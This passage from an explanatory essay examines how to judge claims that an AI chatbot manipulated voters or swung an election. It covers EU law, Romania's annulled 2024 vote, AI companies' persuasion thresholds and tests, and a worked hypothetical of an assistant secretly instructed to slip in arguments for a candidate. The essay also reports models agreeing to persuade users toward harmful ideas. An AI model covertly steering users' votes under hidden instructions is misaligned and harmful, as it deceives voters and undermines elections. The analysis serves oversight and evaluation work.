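The right threshold depends on the decision being made. An accusation of manipulation requires evidence of how the AI influenced voters, but no minimum number of votes. A claim that manipulation decided the election should be tested with the margin rule, counting only the votes that manipulation changed. If the chatbot in the example won 800 of its 1,000 votes with honest arguments and 200 with lies, the lies added 400 votes to A's lead, too few to account for a win by 1,500.

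The margin rule can also give a reason for a figure such as "at least one percentage point". Suppose that before an election, an assessor expects the winner to lead by about 0.2 points and a tenth of voters to use the chatbot. An effect of one point among users could then decide the race, because 0.2 divided by twice 0.1 is one. The forecast is uncertain, so 0.99 points would do equally well, but an assessor who chose ten points or a hundredth of a point would have to explain why.

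## Thresholds in law and in AI company policies

Lawmakers, courts and AI companies all forbid some kinds of influence. Some of their rules depend on the means used and others on the effect or the harm, so the same chatbot can break one rule and comply with another. Very few of the rules set a numerical threshold.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that amendments from the European Parliament led to a wider ban that also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques.

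The ban has four elements:

1. *Means*: an AI system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. *Distortion*: the objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. *Impaired decision*: the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
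4. *Harm*: this causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All of these conditions must hold, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The article therefore does not prohibit a lie that harms nobody or an honest argument that does great harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

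The Act does not define "manipulative". Its preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so even an open guilt trip could count if it were strong enough. The word "purposefully" seems to require intention, but the Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate, because an effect can be enough without an objective. On that reading, a company could be liable for a chatbot that learned in training to frighten users. An assistant that accidentally leans towards A, as in case 5, would probably not be covered, because a lean is not a manipulative technique.

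The second and third elements closely follow a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices. They use the same comparison as the definition of an effect, between what a person decided and what they would otherwise have decided. But "appreciably" describes how badly the technique impairs a person's judgement, and there is no minimum number of people affected. If a deceptive chatbot causes ten users in 1,000 to switch to A, those ten have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, even though nobody can identify them.

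Harm is the hardest element to apply to elections. The guidelines discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They tell authorities to consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the victims are, but they set no minimum. Fear of an invented hospital closure may count as psychological harm. A voter tricked into choosing A over B has also lost something, but that loss does not clearly fit any of the listed kinds of harm.

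Under the Act, a company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A different part of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to influence the result of an election or how people vote, with an exception for tools that voters never encounter, such as software for organising a campaign. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These rules apply whether or not the system deceives people or causes harm, and however small its effect. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that, according to the guidelines, some uses of a high-risk system may also be prohibited.

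### When a court can annul an election

Election law has long had a threshold for effect. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommended in its 2002 *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* that a court or other appeal body be able to annul an election if irregularities may have affected the outcome. The irregularity can be anything from a miscounted ballot box to illegal campaign funding, so nobody has to show manipulation. But a lawful chatbot that changed the winner through honest arguments would not be grounds for annulment.

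The word "may" means that a court has to find only that the result could have been different, not that it would have been. Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how much this distinction matters.

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent whom few had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election. Among other reasons, it said that voters had been manipulated and that candidates had not had equal opportunities. It attributed both to the undisclosed use of digital technology and AI and to undeclared funding.

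Romania's president had released intelligence documents two days earlier. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and payments of about $381,000 from one account holder to people promoting Georgescu. These figures describe the means of influence and, to some extent, voters' exposure to it. The documents contained no estimate of how many people voted differently as a result, and the court made none.

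The vote totals at least show how many votes the TikTok campaign would have had to win to put Georgescu in the run-off. Only the top two candidates went through, and Georgescu finished about 351,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. If the campaign won votes only from minor candidates and people who would have stayed at home, it would have needed about that many, or nearly 4% of the votes cast. If it took them equally from Georgescu's two closest rivals, about 234,000 would have been enough, because each vote he gained would also have cost one of them a vote.

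The contest for second place was far closer, with Elena Lasconi beating Ciolacu by 2,740 votes. If the TikTok campaign took 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed who would face Georgescu. So it is easy to argue that the irregularities *may* have affected the outcome. It is much harder to establish whether they put Georgescu himself in the run-off, and nobody had the evidence to do so.

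The Venice Commission responded in January 2025 with an urgent report on when constitutional courts may cancel elections. It accepted that illegal online campaigning could justify annulment, but only in exceptional circumstances. It said that a court should identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. It recognised that the influence of an online campaign is difficult to prove.

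A low threshold is easier to defend for recounting one polling station than for cancelling a national vote. The test also gives losers an incentive to challenge the result of a close race, since almost any irregularity may have affected it.

### Google DeepMind's capability level

AI companies mostly base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, so that they can act before anyone misuses it. The EU encourages this through a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which names harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that signatories must assess. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Because this description includes persuasion, it could cover honest influence that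 Article 5(1)(a) permits. The code does not define how many people count as a large population, and companies choose their own levels of acceptable risk.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. In the version from April 2026, which appears in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it meets these conditions:

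- *Means*: it has "manipulative capabilities".
- *Effect*: they are sufficient for it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts.
- *Harm*: the likely result is additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

The framework gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe". Google DeepMind labels the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a great deal.

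Google DeepMind could still release a model that reached the threshold, but it would first have to produce a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company also recommends stronger protection against model theft. It decided against the most expensive security measures because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly, giving society time to defend itself.

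#### How the company tests for it

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates *process harms*, which occur when manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, from *outcome harms*, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. The framework covers only outcome harms, so a chatbot that deceived millions of people with no serious consequences would not reach the threshold.

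Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people in the UK, using much the same method as in its later experiments. It compared flashcards with a chatbot instructed to persuade and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and reported the differences as odds ratios.

Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was not near its alert threshold, an earlier warning level meant to leave a safety margin. The report's discussion of the results does not specify the threshold, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to it.

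The small sample weakens the finding that the two models were equally effective. The chatbot condition had 421 people. If half of them used each model, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more on a choice that half of people make. The test also measures persuasion by any means. The chatbot was free to ignore the manipulative techniques, so a model could score highly by giving excellent arguments.

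Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, both when instructed to persuade and when only asked to help. This did not count towards the threshold, because Google DeepMind relies mainly on effectiveness. In later experiments with the same model, Google DeepMind found that using more cues did not reliably make it more persuasive.

The company has since expanded its published assessments. Harmful manipulation takes up about three pages of the Gemini 3 Pro report and about 15 of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). xAI also assesses harmful manipulation under its own framework, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of that framework's 2026 changes but objects that it still depends on internal judgement with little external accountability.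 Vague wording makes this worse. If the framework defined "substantially" with a number, critics could at least argue about whether a published result exceeded it.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion before Google DeepMind did. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, released in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of risk, each rated low, medium, high or critical. A model rated medium for persuasion could produce content about as effective as typical human writing. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

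These levels depended only on how effectively a model persuaded people, so a model that persuaded honestly would be rated the same as an equally effective one that lied. The exception may be the critical level, which is hard to imagine reaching by honest means.

In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model wrote arguments more persuasive than those of 80% to 90% of people on ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. It described anything above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. But a percentile only ranks writers against each other, and even the most persuasive writer may change very few votes if people hardly ever change their minds.

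In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), limits the tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI does not say there which of these criteria persuasion fails. In a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

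OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm in unusually specific terms, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An election decided by lies would qualify only if the winner went on to cause harm on that scale. The numerical threshold makes the rule easier to check, but it also means that damage to democracy doesn't count as severe harm in itself.

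The other criteria are more debatable. Experiments can measure persuasion, but measuring its effect on an election is much harder. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI was thinking of everyday, reversible influence, and that more capable models might persuade in ways nobody can undo. Even with current systems, whether influence is reversible depends on the case. A voter can change her mind after an election, but she can't take back her vote. Romania had to cancel an entire election so that people could vote again.

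Google DeepMind also thinks harm from manipulation would be relatively slow and treated this as a reason for lighter safeguards, while OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now leave persuasion to society and regulators or handle it through its existing policies. A few months later, OpenAI signed the EU code of practice, which commits it to assessing harmful manipulation in some form.

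### Rules for how models behave

OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its usage rules, investigations of covert influence campaigns, and the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec bar models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, or emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. Models may write persuasive political material for a general audience, but may not help to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups.

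Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about. This is close to Breakey's sunlight test, and the condition on emotional appeals resembles Noggle's account of trickery. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they are not supposed to be able to make it act against its users, for example by creating false urgency or making threats.

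Both sets of rules concern the methods used to influence people. A violation of either requires no effect or harm, so a single manipulative reply breaks them even if the user ignores it. They therefore fit the sense of manipulation in which an attempt is enough.

These rules matter only if models follow them. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to talk users into plainly harmful ideas when told to. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so 35% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. Google DeepMind had found Gemini 3 Pro well below its capability threshold, but that threshold was not meant to measure willingness. Because the topics were extreme, the results don't show how often the same models would agree to campaign for an ordinary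 candidate.

### Two chatbots under the rules

Suppose the labelled, truthful chatbot in case 1 and the assistant with secret instructions in case 3 both operate in the EU, and each wins ten votes per 1,000 users. The table applies the AI Act's ban on manipulation to each.

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Case 1: labelled, true facts | Case 3: secret arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | No, unless the selection of facts misleads | Probably, because users think the assistant is neutral |
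| Objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Probably not, if users understand its role | Probably, because the campaign relies on that mistake to change votes |
| Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | No, if users can look for the other side | Arguable, since the arguments are true but users don't know to discount them |
| Significant harm | Hard to establish | Hard to establish |

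Case 1 does not meet the first element, and the guidelines distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation for much the same reasons. Case 3 probably meets the first two elements and might meet the third. The campaign's best defence is on the fourth, because its lawyers could accept that the assistant deceived people but dispute that anyone suffered significant harm. A regulator might answer that the whole electorate did if the deception changed who governs, but that would stretch a list of physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. The classification of election systems as high-risk is a more secure basis for regulating both chatbots, though it would permit them if their developers met the requirements.

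Google DeepMind's threshold applies to what a model is capable of, not to what a campaign does with it, so the two cases are the same under it if they use the same model. It is unclear whether one extra vote per hundred users would be a substantial change in behaviour. If the model reached the threshold, the safeguards would have to cover both uses, although there would be more reason for a monitoring system to flag the secret instructions.

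The company rules on conduct do distinguish between the cases. Secretly arguing for A is the kind of influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing, and it conflicts with the Model Spec's restrictions on steering users if the assistant hides whose side it is on. Case 1 passes the rules on manipulation but could still break OpenAI's rules on use, which restrict even honest political campaigning. If a campaign lost access to its chatbot for that reason, it would not mean that anyone had found manipulation.

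## One claim assessed from start to finish

This example is invented, except for the experimental results it uses. Four million people vote in an election, and A beats B by 20,000 votes. During the campaign, 1.6 million of those voters (40%) used the same AI assistant. After the election, an employee leaks an instruction that the company added to the assistant eight weeks before polling day at the request of A's campaign. As in case 3, the assistant was to slip arguments for A into conversations about other things and keep the instruction secret. A newspaper reports that "the assistant manipulated voters and decided the election".

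The 40% figure favors the accusation. McQue cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used AI chatbots. If voters are similar, a single assistant would need to reach about four in five chatbot users to reach 40% of voters.

### Restating the accusation

The headline combines three claims: that somebody tried to manipulate voters, that this changed some votes, and that it changed enough of them to reverse the result. The first claim needs no number. The third could read:

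"Among the 1.6 million voters who used the assistant in the last eight weeks of the campaign, the secret instruction caused more than 0.625% to switch from B to A."

The figure comes from the margin rule. Each switch changes A's lead by two votes, so 10,000 switches, or 0.625% of the 1.6 million users, would account for the whole lead. If the instruction only got A's supporters to turn out, accounting for the lead would take 20,000 additional voters, or 1.25% of the users.

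The assessment compares the assistant given the instruction with the same assistant without it. Comparing it with no assistant would attribute to the instruction everything users learned from the assistant about the election, including facts that favoured B.

### Classifying the means

The leaked instruction is the main evidence of deliberate manipulation, meaning an attempt to change votes by deception or by pressure short of coercion. Suppose it resembles the one that Velez and his colleagues wrote for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which they put under the heading "Private confidential goals" and which told the model to make its case "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". An assistant following an instruction like that in favour of A relies on users thinking it is neutral, so it deceives them about something relevant to their vote, even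 if every argument it makes for A is true.

The company might appeal to the narrower definition used by Susser and colleagues, which requires manipulation to exploit a vulnerability in how people make decisions, as well as being hidden. It could say that a true sentence about A's housing policy exploits nothing. But people who have relied on an assistant for recipes and tenancy advice are less guarded with it than they would be if A's campaign published the same sentences under its own name, and the instruction takes advantage of that.

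To apply the second working definition, careless manipulation, which is adapted from Klenk, an assessor needs evidence about how the company chose its wording. Velez and his colleagues tested their wording on real opening messages and scored it on how often the assistant raised the subject, how natural this seemed, and whether the versions for and against were balanced. Those were sensible criteria for an experiment on stealth. But if a company instructed its assistant to favour A and tested that instruction only for frequency and naturalness, it would be careless in Klenk's sense, because it would not know whether users were learning anything relevant to their choice.

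If the company's records showed that it had rejected wordings that misled people, the finding of carelessness would be weaker, but the finding of deliberate manipulation would not change, because the secrecy was part of the plan.

### From one point to 32,000 votes

Nobody has run an experiment on this invented assistant, so the assessor has to use an estimate from another study. The stealth experiment is the closest match because it also compared people who used a secretly instructed assistant for eight weeks with people who used the same assistant without the instruction for the same period. The estimated effect on support for a basic income was one percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. About 81% of each group completed the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

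One percent of 1.6 million is 16,000 voters. If all of them switched from B to A, the lead changed by 32,000, which is more than the 20,000 by which A won. The table repeats the calculation for other effects:

| Effect among users, in percentage points | Net switches from B to A | Change in A's lead | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 (bottom of the interval) | −25,600 | −51,200 | A wins by 71,200 |
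| 0 | 0 | 0 | A wins by 20,000 |
| 0.25 | 4,000 | 8,000 | A wins by 12,000 |
| 0.625 | 10,000 | 20,000 | A tie |
| 1 (the estimate) | 16,000 | 32,000 | B wins by 12,000 |
| 3.7 (top of the interval) | 59,200 | 118,400 | B wins by 98,400 |

The estimate exceeds the margin, but the data do not establish that the instruction affected votes. The interval runs from a loss of 51,200 votes in A's lead to a gain of 118,400. If the secret instruction had no effect, an experiment of this size would still produce an estimate of one point or more in the intended direction about 22% of the time. Multiplying the estimate by 1.6 million voters makes it look substantial but increases its error by the same factor.

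A much larger experiment could narrow the range. The comparison used 2,566 people. If the true effect were one point, a similar experiment would need about 265,000 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect was above 0.625 points.

The 32,000 figure also depends on every affected voter switching sides. In the experiment, the researchers counted a neutral answer as a vote against a basic income, so some of the changes they recorded were between neutrality and support. The nearest equivalent in an election might be a person who votes for A instead of staying at home. If all 16,000 affected voters were like that, A's lead grew by only 16,000, and A would have won anyway.

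### Counting exposure only once

In the experiment, 40% of the people with the secretly instructed assistant never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. A careful reader might therefore reduce the estimate to allow for users who never heard the arguments:

1,600,000 × 60% × 1% = 9,600 voters

That would change the lead by 19,200, and A would have won by 800 votes without the instruction. But this calculation is wrong. The researchers compared everyone they had assigned to the secretly instructed assistant with everyone they had not, whether or not the subject came up, so the one-point average already includes the people who heard nothing. Multiplying by 60% counts them twice, and in this example the mistake reverses the apparent result.

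To show exposure as a separate step, an assessor has to start from the larger effect on people who were exposed. Assignment to the secret instruction made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side, so the effect on those people is one point divided by 0.51, or about 1.96 points. 51% of 1.6 million is 816,000, and 1.96% of that is about 16,000, the same total as before.

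The assessor needs to multiply by the 40% of voters who used the assistant, because everyone in the experiment had one. Applying the one-percentage-point effect to all four million voters would give 40,000 switches instead of 16,000.

Estimates from paid conversations need to be reduced to account for exposure, because the researchers made sure that every participant had the conversation. The single open conversation in the stealth experiment moved support by 21 points. Applied to all 1.6 million users, that would give 336,000 switches, but only if every user had a similar conversation.

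If exposure in the company's logs was lower than in the experiment, the assessor should reduce the estimate proportionally. Suppose the instruction made users only 30 points more likely to hear arguments for A, instead of 51. The estimate would fall to 30/51 of a point, or about 0.59, assuming the arguments worked equally well on those who heard them.

### Adjusting the borrowed figure

The interval from −1.6 to 3.7 covers only the uncertainty due to chance, so it doesn't account for the several ways the experiment differed from the invented election.

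Velez and colleagues paid participants to use the assistant and later added prompts about the economy so that the subject would come up more often. They estimate that without the prompts, it would have taken 11 more weeks for as many people to encounter the subject. By then, the invented election would be over. Before the prompts were added, only a third of the experimental assistant's users had encountered the subject. If that share, rather than 60%, applied to the invented assistant and the effect shrank in proportion, A's lead would have grown by about 17,800 votes.

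But the election itself may create chances to mention A. Anthropic reported that about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day in 2026, up from 5.75% in September. An assistant could mention A naturally in many of those conversations.

The choice of issue matters more, since the researchers expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income. Nobody knows how much smaller they would be. If the effect were a quarter as large, or 0.25 points, 4,000 people would switch and A's lead would grow by 8,000. A would still have won by 12,000 without the instruction. The 0.25 is an illustration, but it is plausible, and it leads to the opposite conclusion from the borrowed estimate.

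The experimental assistant also argued against whatever each person already believed, so nearly everyone could move in the direction it pushed. The invented assistant pushes everyone towards A, including people who already support A and can't switch to A. If half the users supported A and the instruction moved 1% of the other half to A, 8,000 people would switch and the lead would change by 16,000. The instruction might also have led some of A's supporters to vote when they otherwise wouldn't have, or stopped some from switching to B, which would add to the change in the lead.

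The direction of the argument may matter too. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, opponents of basic income moved by 0.057 standard deviations when the assistant argued for it, and supporters moved by 0.022 when it argued against. The difference is not just that supporters were more stubborn, because the open conversation moved them more than it moved opponents. The assistant worked in arguments for basic income with 65% of the people it was supposed to win over, and arguments against with 56% of those it was supposed to turn against it. An instruction to praise A might therefore work better than an instruction to criticise B.

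Some differences could make the borrowed figure too low. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in which the subject could come up in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them the effect on attitudes was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, which suggests that a remark on the eve of the election could have more effect than one in September. This evidence is weak because membership in the group depended on what people chose to talk about. The company could also use a more persuasive model. In a separate test with a single conversation, the experiment's default model moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and the alternative, Claude Sonnet 5, moved them by 0.82. Only 28% of participants in the main experiment ever used the alternative.

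The true effect on votes for a well-known candidate is probably below one point, mainly because of the choice of issue. That reason would be much weaker for a candidate whom voters barely knew.

### Three verdicts

The leaked instruction meets the definition of deliberate manipulation, so the evidence supports the claim that somebody tried to manipulate voters. The attempt should be attributed to the company and A's campaign rather than to "the assistant". Because the definition covers attempts, this conclusion holds even if the instruction didn't win any votes.

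The instruction probably changed some votes, but the experiment does not establish that it did. Attitudes moved very slightly in the intended direction on the measure the researchers had planned in advance, and it would be surprising if none of 1.6 million users had been affected. The number of votes changed is unknown, and the instruction could even have left A with fewer votes overall if enough users noticed the bias and resented it.

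The claim that the instruction decided the election is unproven. It would be true if the net number of switches exceeded 10,000, but the evidence is consistent with both zero and far more than 10,000.

The newspaper's wording is harder to justify because it implies that *manipulation* decided the election. Some users would have found the arguments for A just as convincing from an openly partisan source. For the newspaper's claim to be true, even if 16,000 people switched, more than 10,000 of them (62.5%) must have done so only because they did not know whose side the assistant was on. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced a chatbot's effect by about 46%. If secrecy accounted for that share of the switches, it added only about 14,700 votes to A's lead. But a warning is not the same as revealing the instruction, so the true share could be higher or lower.

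The company may hold better evidence. If it first gave the instruction to a random half of its users, as software companies often do when they test a change, researchers could compare the halves. US state voter files record who voted, so with 800,000 people in each half, researchers could detect a difference in turnout of about 0.2 percentage points. The files don't record who people voted for, so measuring vote switching would require a very large survey.

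Without that evidence, the newspaper could print: "The company secretly instructed its assistant to favour A. This probably influenced some voters, but nobody has reliably estimated how many, and A might have won anyway."

### The same numbers with a labelled chatbot

Now suppose that the 1.6 million voters had used the labelled, truthful campaign chatbot in case 1, and that the estimate was still one point, with the same interval.

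| Claim | Case 3: secret instruction | Case 1: labelled, true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tried to manipulate voters | Yes | No, unless the campaign chose the facts to mislead |
| The chatbot changed some votes | Probably, but the number is unknown | Probably, but the number is unknown |
| The chatbot decided the election | Unproven | Unproven |
| Manipulation decided the election | Unproven | No, if its influence was honest |

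If a later study proved that 16,000 people had switched, B would have a serious grievance in case 3 but not in case 1, where B would have lost to a campaign with a good chatbot.

The careless definition could complicate the first row for case 1. Klenk accepts that his account makes many ordinary sales manipulative, because sellers often don't care whether they are showing buyers any reason to buy. It would also make a campaign manipulative if the campaign used true facts only because they tested well. Klenk doesn't see this as a problem, because on his account manipulation is not always wrong. A newspaper that adopted his definition would have to explain this to its readers.

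In practice, the numbers would differ. The texting campaign in Wisconsin led to about one conversation for every hundred voters it contacted. At that rate, a labelled chatbot would reach 40,000 of the four million voters. Even if each conversation were as effective as the open one in the stealth experiment, at 21 points, 8,400 people would switch, A's lead would grow by 16,800, and A would still have won.

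### A checklist for published claims

1. Find out who is supposed to have influenced whom, over what period, and compared with what. If the report doesn't specify a comparison, it hasn't stated an effect.
2. Look for evidence about the means, such as instructions, transcripts or internal messages. A change in votes is not evidence of manipulation.
3. Check which definition of manipulation the writer is using, and whether the verdict would survive a different one.
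4. Check whether the study measured votes, stated intentions, or points on an attitude scale.
5. Read the whole range as well as the estimate. See whether it includes zero, and whether it includes effects too small to change the result.
6. Ask whether the estimate describes everyone who had access to the chatbot or only people who had a persuasive conversation. Multiply by the share who had the conversation only in the second case.
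7. List the differences between the study and the election, including payment, topic and timing, and work out which way each would push the estimate.
8. Compare the change in the lead with the actual lead. Count two votes for each person who switched between the leading candidates and one for each person who turned out or stayed at home.
9. If the claim is that manipulation decided the election, subtract the votes that the same arguments would have won honestly.
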